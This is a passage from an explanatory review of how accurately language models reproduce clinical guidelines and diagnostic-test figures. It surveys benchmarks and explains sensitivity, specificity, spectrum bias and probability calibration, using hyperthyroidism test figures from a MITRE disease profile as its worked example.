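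*Measuring Consistency Between Large Language Models' Responses to Preventive Care Queries* (Johnson and Gaissmaier, 2026) covers all 142 recommendations that the US Preventive Services Task Force (USPSTF) had published by May 2025. The Task Force gives each preventive service a letter grade based on its net benefit and the certainty of the evidence. For each recommendation, a fictional user to whom it applied asked a language model for advice. One user was a 70-year-old man who had smoked and wanted to know whether to be screened for a bulge in the main abdominal artery. Another language model judged whether the answer matched the recommendation.

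| Grade | Meaning | Recommendations | Answers that matched, ten models in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Recommended, substantial benefit | 14 | 93% |
| B | Recommended, at least moderate benefit | 40 | 84% |
| C | Offer selectively, small benefit | 8 | 95% |
| D | Recommended against | 22 | 83% |
| I | Insufficient evidence | 58 | 41% |

In 2025, the best of 28 models matched 66.92% of the recommendations. A year later, the best of ten, Claude Opus 4.8, matched 87.77%. Three models scored about the same in both rounds, so the improvement came from the newer models rather than from a change in the test. When prompted to reason step by step, GPT-5.5 reached 95.96%.

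Most mismatches came from hedging. In 2026, the judging model classified 85% of answers as non-committal or as sending the user elsewhere for more information. This explains the high score for grade C, which itself leaves the decision to the doctor and patient. Part of the hedging was due to the user's request for "non-binding, hypothetical advice" in the prompt. Without that wording, the share of such answers fell to 51%. When Johnson and Gaissmaier asked for a letter grade, which ruled out hedging, the two best models gave the official grade 94.37% of the time. The models could evidently reproduce more of the recommendations than their conversational answers suggested.

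Newer models still often refer users to professionals. *Curbside Chatbots*, a November 2026 audit of mental health advice, found that Claude Fable 5 did so in 79.4% of answers and GPT-5.6 Sol in 90.6%. A referral is often sensible, but it can make a correct answer look like a mismatch when answers are compared with a reference.

Even when the models only had to give a letter, they did worst on grade I, which the Task Force uses when it finds too little evidence to judge a service. Concordance and accuracy can also differ for this grade. A model that recommends a grade I screening test departs from the guideline and overstates the evidence, but its recommendation could still be right, because nobody yet knows whether the test does more good than harm.

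The two "raters" that assigned the scores were runs of the same model, so their high agreement shows that the judging was consistent but does not show that it was correct. Johnson and Gaissmaier also had no human comparison, so it is unknown how often practising doctors would have matched the Task Force.

### Recognising a recommendation and applying it

A model may recognise a recommendation when someone else states it but fail to offer it when a patient needs it. Tan, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *A Decade-Scale Benchmark Evaluating LLMs' Clinical Practice Guidelines Detection and Adherence*, measured these two abilities separately with a test they named CPGBench. They extracted 32,155 recommendations from 3,418 guidelines issued in nine countries and regions and by two international bodies. They used DeepSeek-R1 to write a conversation between a patient and a clinician based on each recommendation.

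In the first task, a model read the whole conversation and had to identify the recommendation and name the guideline. In the second, the conversation stopped just before the clinician gave the recommendation, and the model wrote the next reply. GPT-4o judged the results. The table shows results for four of the eight models.

| Model | Recognised the recommendation | Named the guideline | Gave the recommendation itself |
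|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79.5% | 29.7% | 63.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 89.6% | 13.2% | 50.0% |
| GPT-4o | 82.7% | 7.9% | 41.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | 79.4% | 5.3% | 21.8% |

Llama 3 8B, a small model, recognised as many recommendations as GPT-5 but gave only about a third as many itself. Recognition is therefore a poor guide to what a model would write in a profile. The recognition task mostly tests reading, because the recommendation is already in the text. DeepSeek-R1 may also have had an advantage in that task because it had written the conversations.

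The second task is closer to writing from the model's own knowledge, but its scoring is strict. The judge looked for one specific recommendation in a single reply, so a model that sensibly asked another question first would fail. In other cases the judge was too lenient. One guideline recommended a specific drug for a cancer of the eye, and GPT-4o passed by mentioning immunotherapy in general.

A correct reply also does not prove that the model had learned the guideline. GPT-4o gave some recommendations that appear in guidelines published after its release. Tan and colleagues examined 20 of these cases and found that the advice had often appeared in an earlier edition or in older research. Sometimes the advice, such as encouraging a reluctant person to seek help, needed no medical source.

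For advice where a delay could cause severe harm within hours or days, GPT-5 recognised more of the recommendations (86.9%) but gave slightly fewer (61.3%). These omissions matter more than the average score because they could hurt someone quickly.

All eight models date from August 2025 or earlier, and later tests suggest that applying guidelines remains difficult. In *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave nine models, the newest from April 2026, 1,586 decisions based on the guidelines of the National Comprehensive Cancer Network, a US body. No model gave a fully correct answer on 35.7% of them. The failures were concentrated in decisions where the model first had to work out which part of the guideline applied to the patient. A program scored the answers partly by comparing wording, so it may have rejected some good ones,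 although two oncologists mostly agreed with its scoring of a sample.

Zhang and colleagues also compared the models with what doctors had done in 419 published cases of colorectal cancer. In 66.4% of the cases, no model matched the doctors' treatment. But journals tend to publish unusual cases, so a model could follow the guideline and still differ from the doctor. Agreement with guidelines should therefore be scored separately from agreement with practice.

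*KlinikeBench* (September 2026) tests even newer models. To pass one of its 333 tasks, a model must make the right diagnosis, take all the required clinical actions and ask every essential question. Claude Opus 5.5 passed 28.8% and GPT-6 Astra 24.3%, although their best scores on a single measure were 90.7% and 88.0%. So late-2026 models can get the main point right and still leave out something important. The tasks did not involve writing disease profiles, so the results do not show how complete such a profile would be.

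### How far a guideline can serve as the standard

"Validated" has no fixed meaning for a clinical text. The MITRE team used the word for a reference chapter, a review and a magazine summary. Tan and colleagues reserve "clinical practice guideline" for a document in which an expert panel has systematically reviewed the evidence, weighed benefits against harms and issued recommendations. The better guidelines state how strong each recommendation is and how certain the evidence is, often using a system called GRADE. Position papers and consensus statements may look similar but often rest on weaker evidence. Tan's team collected 6,115 possible guidelines, and its automatic filter removed 1,323 of them, more than a fifth, as not meeting the team's definition.

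The reference's date matters as much as the method. *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge* (Zeng, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) compared successive versions of guidelines and found 1,709 changed recommendations. The most common change was a new recommendation (541 cases). Others altered a dose or threshold, widened or narrowed the group of eligible patients, or withdrew the advice. Training on both versions exposes a model to two answers to the same question, and a researcher who scores the model against the older version will penalise it for giving the newer answer.

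Clinical guidelines take a long time to update. *Large Language Models for Oncology Guideline Maintenance* (Knauer, Greß and colleagues, 2026) followed a German-language guideline on peripheral T-cell lymphoma, a group of rare blood cancers. Work on replacing the 2021 edition began in February 2024, and doctors kept using that edition until the new one was published 20 months later, in October 2025.

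Two months before the new edition was published, the team gave the 2021 edition to two models with web search and asked them to propose an update. The new edition contained 30 substantive changes. With half credit for partial matches, OpenAI's o4-mini-high predicted 40% of them and Gemini 2.5 Pro 36.7%. Both models identified major trial results but missed every change to radiotherapy. They tended to present new treatments as replacements where the committee listed them as alternatives. OpenAI's model also cited 12 studies that do not exist.

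The other 60% of the models' knowledge was not necessarily wrong. The task required them to predict a committee's judgement as well as find the evidence, and Knauer and colleagues accept that the committee may have overlooked some valid points. The scores also come from a single guideline, which had undergone an unusually thorough revision.

The models did much better on a simpler task: supplying details such as the number of participants and the main results for 80 landmark cancer trials, given only the trials' names. With web search, o4-mini-high scored 99.2% and Gemini 94.8%. Gemini still scored 82.3% without web search, which suggests that a large model can recall many published figures from training. But these trials were famous, and the scoring gave half credit for a result that was up to ten percentage points off, which could be too wide a margin for a figure in a disease profile.

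Knauer and colleagues then had the same two models look for errors in 28 guidelines that the same publisher had updated in 2025. They found a median of 16.5 errors of language or form per guideline, mostly grammar and misspelled medical terms. They also found content errors, including a wrong formula for the Sokal score, which estimates risk in chronic myeloid leukaemia. That mistake could make a high-risk patient appear low-risk and change the first treatment. A model that copied the formula would be wrong even though it matched the guideline. The doctors confirmed the errors that the models flagged but did not search the guidelines themselves, so nobody knows how many the models missed.

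Guidelines also differ between countries. Johnson and Gaissmaier cite earlier research showing that national recommendations on preventive care often conflict. In the lymphoma test, the models were updating a German guideline but described drugs approved in the United States or Japan as the current standard of care. That description might have been correct in an American profile. A profile should therefore specify the country it covers, and a fair test should use a guideline from that country.

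Guidelines leave many questions unanswered. The Task Force found the evidence insufficient in 58 of its 142 recommendations (41%). Tan and colleagues note that rare diseases often have too little evidence to support a robust guideline, which leaves models without a standard where their own knowledge is hardest to check.

Even a current, careful guideline may lack the figures that a disease profile needs. Guidelines are built from recommendations about what to do for which patients. Tan and colleagues extracted each recommendation's context, action, goal, strength and evidence level, none of which shows how many patients have palpitations. A Task Force grade summarises the balance of benefit and harm but doesn't include a test's sensitivity. A model could match every recommendation on thyroid disease and still give the wrong percentage for every symptom. The Orphanet comparison would not have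 caught these errors either, because it checked whether a model listed a feature, not the frequency it gave.

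## How a correct test figure becomes wrong in another setting

One of the MITRE physicians suspected that the first hyperthyroidism profile contained test figures reused out of context. Such an error is hard to notice because the number is genuine, and a reader who looks it up may well find it in a good journal.

A test's sensitivity is the share of people with a given *target condition* (the exact condition that the researchers want the test to detect) whose result passes a given threshold. It is measured in a particular population, using a particular method (the reference method) to establish who has the condition. A profile that gives only "90% sensitivity" leaves out nearly all of this. The figure is out of context when someone applies it to a different population, threshold, target condition or reference method without evidence that it still holds. The same is true of specificity.

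### From a test result to a probability

Doctors use sensitivity and specificity to work out how probable a disease is once they have a test result. They also need the *pre-test probability*, which is the probability that the patient has the disease before the result is known. For someone picked at random from a population, this equals the prevalence. Bayes' rule combines the three numbers. For a positive result:

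probability of disease = (sensitivity × pre-test probability) ÷ [(sensitivity × pre-test probability) + (1 − specificity) × (1 − pre-test probability)]

The calculation divides the share of all tested people who are ill and test positive by the share who test positive, whether or not they are ill.

Suppose 10,000 people take a test with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%, like the invented blood test in the opening section.

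| | Screening, 1% are ill | Specialist clinic, 30% are ill | Same clinic, but specificity is 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ill, test positive | 90 | 2,700 | 2,700 |
| Not ill, test positive | 495 | 350 | 1,400 |
| Probability of disease after a positive result | 90/585 = 15% | 2,700/3,050 = 89% | 2,700/4,100 = 66% |

The drop from 89% to 15% between the clinic and the screening programme is well known, and anyone who knows the prevalence can allow for it. The 66% is harder to foresee. People who reach a specialist clinic without having the disease usually have another condition with similar symptoms, and some of these conditions may also turn the test positive. If that lowers the specificity to 80%, a doctor who relies on the published 95% will tell a patient who tests positive that the probability of disease is 89% when it is 66%, and will not be able to detect the mistake from the calculation.

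Likelihood ratios show the same change in a single number. A likelihood ratio is how much a test result multiplies the odds of disease. Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016), in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, give the standard formulas:

positive likelihood ratio = sensitivity ÷ (1 − specificity)

negative likelihood ratio = (1 − sensitivity) ÷ specificity

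With a specificity of 95%, the positive likelihood ratio is 0.90/0.05, or 18. A pre-test probability of 30% means odds of 3 to 7, and a positive result multiplies these by 18 to give 54 to 7, or 89%. With a specificity of 80%, the ratio is only 4.5, so a positive result gives odds of 13.5 to 7, or 66%. The negative likelihood ratio rises only from 0.11 to 0.13, so the probability after a negative result is about 5% instead of 4%.

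### When sensitivity and specificity stay constant

Many medical students learn that prevalence affects what a positive result means but not a test's sensitivity, specificity or likelihood ratios. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* calls sensitivity and specificity "inherently stable measures of test performance" and mentions exceptions only in parentheses.

The arithmetic behind this claim is correct. Each figure uses only one column of the opening section's table, where 45 of 900 healthy people tested positive. If researchers added another 900 healthy people of the same kind, the prevalence would fall from 10% to about 5%, but 90 of the 1,800 healthy people would test positive, so the specificity would still be 95%.

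The claim depends on the words "of the same kind". *Bayes' theorem, the ROC diagram and reference values*, an article on laboratory medicine, includes this condition by treating sensitivity and specificity as constants for a defined measuring system and clinical problem. In practice, a population with a different prevalence usually contains a different mix of patients. Usher-Smith and colleagues point out that most diseases range from clearly absent to clearly present, and that tests most often misclassify people near the dividing line. A test's accuracy therefore depends on how many people are near that line.

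A simulation showed how much a test's accuracy can change with the prevalence of a disease. Each simulated person had a true value of some trait, and a value of 7 or more counted as disease. The test measured the trait with some error. When the population's average value was lowered, the disease became rarer and a larger share of the people who had it were only just above 7. Across the range of prevalences, sensitivity and specificity varied by about 30 percentage points and the likelihood ratios varied tenfold.

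In a second simulation, the ill and the healthy formed two separate clusters, with few people near the line. When 20% of people were ill, the test had a sensitivity of 98% and a specificity of 99%, compared with 85% and 95% at the same prevalence in the first simulation. A study's figures may therefore not apply in a clinic even if the prevalence is the same in both.

Similarly, across 6,909 accuracy studies from 552 Cochrane meta-analyses, sensitivity tended to be higher and specificity lower where the disease was more common. From the lowest to the highest quarter of prevalence, the odds of a positive result in an ill person were multiplied by 1.47, and the odds of a negative result in a healthy person by 0.47. These factors would change a test's sensitivity from 90% to about 93% and its specificity from 95% to about 90%, which would lower its positive likelihood ratio from 18 to about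 9.

These are averages, so nobody can use them to correct a figure for a particular test. In an earlier analysis of 23 meta-analyses, Leeflang, Reitsma and colleagues found a statistically significant effect of prevalence in only eight, and no consistent direction for sensitivity (*Variation of a test's sensitivity and specificity with disease prevalence*, 2013). They think prevalence mostly reflects other differences, such as how ill the patients are. They advise doctors to choose studies whose prevalence is close to that of their own patients.

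### Sicker patients and healthier comparison groups

In *Problems of spectrum and bias in evaluating the efficacy of diagnostic tests*, Ransohoff and Feinstein (1978) asked why many tests had looked promising at first but later proved worthless. One reason was that the early studies had included too narrow a range of patients. Almost any test can separate severely ill people from healthy volunteers, but doctors need the test for the people in between. Researchers now call the resulting variation in accuracy between patient groups spectrum bias or the *spectrum effect*.

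Usher-Smith and colleagues illustrate this problem with a fictional family doctor who is considering a test for bacterial infection in patients with coughs and colds. One study compared 40 infected patients from a hospital's ear, nose and throat clinic with 60 patients from its orthopaedic clinic, and reported a sensitivity and specificity of 97%. Another study tested the general population and reported a sensitivity of 72% and a specificity of 92%. If 10% of the doctor's patients have a bacterial infection, a positive result means a 78% probability of infection by the hospital figures but only 50% by the general-population figures. The doctor could easily prescribe more antibiotics after reading the hospital study.

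In a recent study, two antibody tests for Graves' disease were much less sensitive in mild disease than in more severe disease. The tests detect antibodies to the TSH receptor (TRAb), which most people with Graves' disease have. *Measuring thyroid-stimulating hormone receptor antibodies using the IMMULITE® 2000 TSI assay* (Manousou, Olsson and colleagues, 2026) compared the two commercial tests on samples from patients referred to a Swedish hospital. The BRAHMS assay had a sensitivity of 78% in overt hyperthyroidism and 43% in subclinical hyperthyroidism. The IMMULITE assay did better, at 97% and 71%.

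The difference matters most when the result is negative. Of the 46 samples with subclinical hyperthyroidism, 14 came from patients with Graves' disease, a pre-test probability of 30%. A doctor who used the BRAHMS assay's 78% sensitivity from overt disease would calculate that a negative result lowers the probability of Graves' disease to about 9%. But 8 of the 40 negative samples (20%) came from patients with Graves' disease. Because the samples are small, the 95% confidence intervals for sensitivity are wide, from 62% to 90% in overt disease and from 18% to 71% in subclinical disease, so the true gap could be much narrower or wider.

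Specificity also varies with the comparison group. *Best practices in the laboratory diagnosis, prognostication, prediction, and monitoring of Graves' disease* (Kalra, Selim and colleagues, 2024), a guideline for South Asia, lists how often one type of modern TRAb assay is positive in people without Graves' disease. The rate is 0.6% in healthy people, 1–2% in people with Hashimoto's thyroiditis (another autoimmune thyroid disease) and 11% in people with thyroid cancer. The assay's specificity is therefore over 99% against healthy people but 89% against people with thyroid cancer.

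Doctors mainly use the TRAb test to distinguish Graves' disease from other causes of hyperthyroidism, but studies often test people who are easier to tell apart from Graves' patients. *Diagnostic accuracy of a new fluoroenzyme immunoassay for the detection of TSH receptor autoantibodies* (Villalta, D'Aurizio and colleagues, 2018) included 333 people without Graves' disease, of whom 120 were healthy and only 20 had another form of hyperthyroidism. A specificity calculated from all 333 would be a poor measure of how well the test distinguishes Graves' disease from other forms of hyperthyroidism.

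### Thresholds and target conditions

A blood test usually returns a number, and someone has to choose the threshold above which it counts as positive. Raising the threshold misses more people who are ill but produces fewer false alarms.

*Comparison of Five TSH-Receptor Antibody Assays in Graves' disease* gives results for the EliA assay at two thresholds, using the same 83 Graves' patients and 48 people with other diseases. At 2.9 units per litre, the sensitivity was 79.5% and the specificity 93.7%. At 3.3, the figures were 71.1% and 97.9%. The higher threshold raises the positive likelihood ratio from about 13 to about 34, but this apparent improvement comes from two people, because false positives fell from three to one among the 48 people in the comparison group.

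A threshold for one assay may also be wrong for another, even when both report the same units. A result is positive from 1.8 IU/L on the BRAHMS assay and from 0.55 IU/L on the IMMULITE assay, so a result of 1.0 IU/L is negative on the first and positive on the second. Kalra and colleagues therefore tell doctors to use each manufacturer's threshold.

The target condition can also change unnoticed. TRAb detects Graves' disease, which is only one cause of hyperthyroidism. In *A TRAb-First Diagnostic Strategy for Overt Hyperthyroidism*, doctors use the test to find the cause of hyperthyroidism that hormone levels have already shown. Suppose a TRAb assay detects 98% of Graves' cases and, as the first MITRE profile states, Graves' disease accounts for 65% of hyperthyroidism. The test would then be positive in about 64% of people with hyperthyroidism, plus a few false positives. A profile that gave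 the assay "98% sensitivity for hyperthyroidism" would be wrong by about 34 percentage points, although 98% would be correct for Graves' disease.

### How the study decided who was ill

To measure accuracy, researchers need a *reference standard*, the method used to decide which participants really have the condition. If the reference standard makes mistakes, a good test can look poor. In *Impact of Label Noise from Large Language Models Generated Annotations on Evaluation*, Chavoshi, Trivedi and colleagues (2025) simulated a perfect diagnostic program and checked it against labels that a language model had extracted from radiology reports. The labels identified every real case but wrongly marked 10% of healthy people as ill.

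When 10% of people had the disease, the perfect program appeared to have a sensitivity of about 53%. Among 1,000 people, the labels count 190 as ill: the 100 who have the disease and 90 who are healthy. The program correctly flags only the 100, so its measured sensitivity is 100 out of 190. If 30% of people had the disease, the same program would flag 300 of the 370 labeled ill and appear 81% sensitive. The measured sensitivity changes with prevalence even though the program works equally well in both populations.

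Other studies make a test look better than it is. Kohn, Carpenter and Newman, in *Understanding the Direction of Bias in Studies of Diagnostic Test Accuracy*, list several ways this happens, including *incorporation bias*, in which researchers use the test result to help decide who has the disease. Ransohoff and Feinstein had already warned that researchers must establish the diagnosis independently of the test.

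The Swedish TRAb study shows how difficult that is. The hospital's doctors regarded a positive BRAHMS result as diagnostic of Graves' disease, and ordered a scan if the result was negative and the hyperthyroidism persisted. Two reviewers later settled each diagnosis from the patient's records, including how the disease had developed over the following years. They had better information than the original doctors, but the antibody result had influenced those records. The BRAHMS assay's 100% specificity is therefore partly due to how doctors made the diagnosis.

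Some conditions have no accepted reference standard. *Five Decades of Infusion Testing in Idiopathic Normal-Pressure Hydrocephalus* (Sahuquillo, Al-Nusaif and colleagues, 2026) covers one of them, a build-up of fluid in the brain that surgeons can sometimes treat with a drain. Because nobody can confirm the diagnosis independently, researchers often count the patients who improve after surgery as the true cases. A sensitivity from such a study measures how well the test predicts benefit from surgery, so a profile that gave it as the sensitivity for the disease would change its meaning.

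### Probabilities stated backwards

A profile might correctly state that 80% of people with hyperthyroidism have palpitations, but the share of people with palpitations who have hyperthyroidism can be much lower. Suppose 1% of a population has hyperthyroidism and 10% of everyone else has palpitations. Among 10,000 people, 80 have both, while 990 have palpitations without hyperthyroidism. Only about 7% of the people with palpitations therefore have hyperthyroidism.

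Test figures can be reversed in the same way. In the Swedish samples with subclinical disease, all 6 positive BRAHMS results came from patients with Graves' disease, but only 6 of the 14 samples from Graves' patients were positive. A model summarising this study could write either "100%" or "43%" after the name of the test, since both appear in the paper, but only 43% is the sensitivity.

A probability of disease after a positive result may also be meaningless outside the study that reported it. In *Performance evaluation and reference interval establishment of Abbott Alinity thyroid-stimulating hormone receptor antibody (TRAb) assay* (2026), 120 of 124 samples from Graves' patients were positive, as was 1 of 163 samples from people with other thyroid diseases. So 120 of the 121 positive results, or 99%, were correct. But the researchers had chosen the mix of patients, and 43% of these samples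 came from people with Graves' disease. In a population where 1% had the disease, the same sensitivity and specificity would make only about 61% of positive results correct. *Critical appraisal of studies of diagnostic test accuracy*, a textbook chapter, warns that studies which recruit ill and healthy people separately cannot provide this probability.

### The test figures in the first hyperthyroidism profile

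The first MITRE profile contains six statements that give a figure for the accuracy of a test.

| Test | Figure in the first profile | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| TSH of 0.1–0.4 mIU/L | 95–100% sensitivity | Wrong range |
| Free T4 of 1.5–4.5 ng/dL and free T3 of 3.0–8.0 pg/mL | 90–95% specificity | Wrong ranges, and the specificity is uninterpretable |
| TRAb, for Graves' disease | 90–95% sensitivity, 95–100% specificity | Reasonable for untreated overt disease |
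| Thyroid peroxidase and thyroglobulin antibodies | 50–70% sensitivity, 80–90% specificity | Uninterpretable |
| Thyroid ultrasound | 80–90% sensitivity | Uninterpretable |
| Radioactive iodine uptake | 80–90% accuracy | Uninterpretable |

The profile correctly starts with TSH, which Kalra and colleagues describe as the most sensitive and specific initial test, but its range of 0.1 to 0.4 is wrong. Manousou and colleagues call a TSH below 0.10 "suppressed", and most of their patients with hyperthyroidism were probably in that group. Even among the 46 samples with subclinical disease, 34 had a TSH below 0.10. TSH was 0.01 in all nine samples with overt disease for which the two antibody assays disagreed. A test that counted only values from 0.1 to 0.4 as positive would miss everyone with a suppressed TSH, so its sensitivity could not be 95–100%.

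The sensitivity would be correct for any TSH below the normal range, but mainly because doctors require a low TSH to diagnose either overt or subclinical hyperthyroidism, so nearly everyone with either diagnosis has one. The upper end of the profile's TSH range is also doubtful, because the Swedish laboratory's normal range starts at 0.30 and it would report a TSH of 0.35 as normal. A Synthea module that took its TSH values from the profile would give patients with severe disease only mildly abnormal results, and some patients normal ones.

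**Free T4 and free T3.** The profile's elevated ranges begin inside the normal ranges. *Triiodothyronine/Free Thyroxine Ratio as a Criterion for the Differentiation Between Graves' Disease and Subacute Thyroiditis*, a study from Iraq, gives a normal free T4 of 0.93–1.7 ng/dL. The Swedish laboratory's range converts to almost exactly the same numbers, and its normal range for free T3 converts to about 2.0–4.4 pg/mL. Someone with a free T4 of 1.6 and a free T3 of 3.5 would be normal by these ranges but hyperthyroid according to the profile. The profile's ranges also stop too low. One Swedish patient with Graves' disease had a free T4 of 101 pmol/L, or about 7.8 ng/dL, well above the profile's upper limit of 4.5.

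The specificity of 90–95% has a different problem. Overt hyperthyroidism is defined as a low TSH with a high T4 or T3, and *Sustained Control of Hyperthyroidism in Graves’ Disease*, a 2026 treatment study, uses the same kind of definition. Among people who already have a low TSH, a high T4 or T3 therefore identifies overt disease with 100% sensitivity and specificity. A lower specificity could make sense if researchers had compared the hormone levels with some other standard, such as an expert's final diagnosis, but the profile doesn't name one, so readers can't tell what the figure measures.

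**Thyroid peroxidase and thyroglobulin antibodies.** The profile gives one pair of figures for two antibodies, and its target condition is "autoimmune thyroid disorders". That group includes Graves' disease, which raises thyroid hormone, and Hashimoto's thyroiditis, which usually lowers it. The figures might be right for one of the antibodies in one of the diseases, but the profile doesn't specify the antibody or the disease. The figures also can't help a doctor decide why a patient is hyperthyroid. Kalra and colleagues note that peroxidase antibodies are also associated with postpartum thyroiditis, which can cause temporary hyperthyroidism.

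The profile states that ultrasound assesses the thyroid's size, nodules and blood supply, then gives a sensitivity of 80–90% without saying for which condition. The figure could refer to detecting nodules, an enlarged gland or the increased blood flow of Graves' disease, and each would need its own study. Even if the profile named the condition, an ultrasound figure would need more context than a blood test figure, because a person interprets the images. *Assessment of radiologic tests* (Begg and McNeil, 1988) lists differences between patients, hospitals and radiologists among the reasons that imaging results may not apply elsewhere.

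**Radioactive iodine uptake.** The general statement is correct: uptake is typically high in Graves' disease and low in thyroiditis. The figure of 80–90% "accuracy" is much less useful. Accuracy is the share of all results that are correct, so it depends on the mix of patients. Suppose the scan has a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 75% for Graves' disease. Its accuracy is 90% if three-quarters of the patients have Graves' disease, and 80% if one-quarter do. The same test could therefore have an accuracy at the top of the profile's range in one clinic and at the bottom in another. Kalra and colleagues add that recent exposure to iodine affects the result, and that the scan cannot distinguish one type of thyroiditis from another. A figure for "differentiating causes" would therefore have to specify which causes.

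Of the six tests, only TRAb, the antibody test, has a clear target condition and plausible figures in the profile. Manousou and colleagues write that doctors expect a normal result in 5–10% of Graves' cases, which matches the profile's sensitivity of 90–95%. Kalra and colleagues quote a sensitivity of 97.4% and a specificity of 99.2% for modern assays, and elsewhere give 99% for both. The first profile's figures are slightly low by that guideline, but they are closer than the guideline's to several results from the five-assay comparison, where sensitivity ranged from 71% to 94%.

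The second profile gives 98%. LabMedica's *Immunoassays Evaluated for Thyroid-Stimulating Receptor Antibody in Graves' Disease* (2021), a trade press article, gives the same figure for patients with untreated Graves' disease. The second profile omits "untreated", although it uses the test at diagnosis, before treatment starts.

A more serious problem is which patients take the test. In the second profile, patients with clear signs of Graves' disease and no thyroid nodules are diagnosed without a TRAb test, so only those with nodules or unclear signs are tested. If these patients tend to have milder disease, the test will probably detect fewer than 98% of the Graves' cases among them. Patients who test negative then get an iodine scan, which the profile assumes identifies 95% of the remaining Graves' cases. That figure may also be too high for cases that the first test missed.

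In a simulation where 1,000 people with Graves' disease take the antibody test, the number sent for a scan after a negative result depends on the sensitivity figure used. It is 20 at 98%, 50 to 100 at 90–95%, and 220 at 78%, the sensitivity of the BRAHMS assay in overt disease.

The second profile words its figures more clearly. It states that TRAb "will be elevated in 98% of cases of GD" (Graves' disease), so the 98% is clearly the share of patients with the disease who test positive. But the profile gives no specificity, and every patient with a positive result receives a diagnosis of Graves' disease. A module based on it would therefore treat false positives as impossible.

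### Whether the model copied the figures

These checks support the physician's view that some of the test figures were wrong, but they do not show where the figures came from. Kramer and colleagues report the suspicion as a possibility. To confirm it, someone would have to find a study with the same figure and show that the model had used it, which is rarely possible with a commercial model.

The figures could have arisen in other ways. In the printed prompt, the team asked for "diagnostic criteria and tests, with sensitivity and specificity data", which may have led the model to give a sensitivity for ultrasound that came from no particular study. The same range, 80–90%, appears for ultrasound, iodine uptake and one of the antibody specificities. That repetition is consistent with this explanation, but also with rounded figures from several real studies. Either way, the reader would get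 a number without its context.

### What to record with a test figure

Readers can reuse a test figure only if they can tell whether their patients and methods match those of the study. Usher-Smith and colleagues cite STARD, a reporting standard for accuracy studies, which asks researchers to describe participants in detail, including how severe their disease was. A disease profile needs a shorter record, and the table shows the minimum, using the BRAHMS assay's sensitivity in subclinical hyperthyroidism as an example.

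| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Measure | Sensitivity: positive results among samples from people with the target condition |
| Value and uncertainty | 43% (6 of 14 samples), 95% confidence interval 18–71% |
| Test | TRAb, BRAHMS TRAK human KRYPTOR assay |
| Threshold | Positive at 1.8 IU/L or above |
| Target condition | Graves' disease |
| Reference standard | Two reviewers' diagnosis after 38–55 months, from records that included the test result |
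| Patients | Untreated, with subclinical hyperthyroidism (low TSH, normal free T4 and free T3) |
| Setting and date | Referrals to a Swedish university hospital, January to April 2019 |
| Source | Manousou and colleagues, results for diagnosis by thyroid function |

The specificity needs a separate record, because it describes the other 32 samples in the subclinical group. For an imaging test, the record should also state who interpreted the images. Any field the source doesn't report should be marked "not stated" rather than left out. Ultrasound in the first MITRE profile would then have a value and a test name, but "not stated" for the threshold, target condition, reference standard, patients and source, so an editor could see at once that the 80–90% should not go into a module.

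## How well models estimate clinical probabilities

Most of the figures in the first MITRE profile describe things like how often a symptom, a cause or a relapse occurs, not how accurate a test is. Several studies have tested how well language models estimate clinical probabilities, but the studies use "probability" for three different quantities, and a model can estimate one well and the others poorly.

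### Three meanings of "probability"

A *population frequency* is a share of a defined group, such as the 80% of people with hyperthyroidism who have palpitations. Disease profiles consist largely of these figures, which researchers can measure by counting people.

Researchers can't check a *patient's probability of disease*, whether estimated before or after a test, from that patient alone, because the patient either has the disease or doesn't. Instead, they check the estimates for many patients together. If the estimates have good *calibration*, about 20% of the patients given a probability of 20% have the disease. If they have good *discrimination*, patients with the disease mostly receive higher probabilities than patients without it.

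A *token probability* is the probability that a model gives to the next word or piece of a word, called a token. For example, if a model has written "palpitations occur in" and gives "80" a probability of 0.6, the 0.6 measures how strongly the model favours that wording, not the share of patients with palpitations or the chance that 80% is correct.

A model's probabilities can be well calibrated without distinguishing patients who have a disease from those who don't. Suppose 11% of a hospital's patients have heart failure and a model gives every patient a probability of 11%. Its estimates match the population frequency and are perfectly calibrated, but they don't distinguish one patient from another. A second model that gives 90% to every patient with heart failure and 60% to everyone else has perfect discrimination, but its probabilities are badly wrong. Either model could write its figures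 with a token probability close to 1, so a high token probability doesn't show that a clinical estimate is accurate.

### Frequencies in a population

In *Performance of Large Language Models in Numerical vs. Semantic Medical Knowledge*, Avnat, Levy and colleagues (2024) generated EBMQA, a set of 105,222 multiple-choice questions, from a database of findings in medical papers. They tested GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, both now old models, on 24,542 of the questions. About 70% of the full set concerns sensitivity, which for a symptom is how often patients with the disease have it, so these questions resemble the symptom lines of a disease profile.

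Most of the numerical questions offered three ranges and "I do not know" as answers. One question, about the association between two disorders, offered less than 5% of cases, 5–42%, and more than 42%. A model could therefore score a point without knowing whether the figure was 6% or 40%, a difference that would matter a lot in a Synthea module.

| | Claude 3 Opus | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical questions answered | 63.7% | 96.4% |
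| Correct, as a share of those answered | 61.3% | 56.7% |
| Correct, as a share of all numerical questions | 39.0% | 54.7% |
| Non-numerical questions correct, as a share of those answered | 68.7% | 68.4% |

The paper's abstract gives Claude's numerical accuracy as 63.7%, but the detailed results show that this is the share of questions it answered, right or wrong. Of every 100 numerical questions, Claude got 39 right and 25 wrong and declined the rest, while GPT-4 got 55 right and 42 wrong (third row of the table, calculated from the published counts). Claude would be the better choice for someone who can find the missing figures elsewhere, and GPT-4 for someone who needs a figure and can tolerate more errors.

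Two physicians and four medical students also answered 100 of the numerical questions. They averaged 82.3% when they could decline to answer, compared with 64.3% for Claude and 55.8% for GPT-4. Always choosing the most common answer would have given a score of 47%.

Eleven of the fifteen authors were employees of Kahun, a company whose diagnostic tool runs on the database that supplied the questions. The company benefits if general-purpose models look weak on medical figures, and its database determined which answers counted as correct. For each answer, the database uses the midpoint between a low and a high estimate, and Avnat and colleagues averaged these midpoints for duplicate questions. A model could therefore lose a point for a figure that matched one of the underlying studies.

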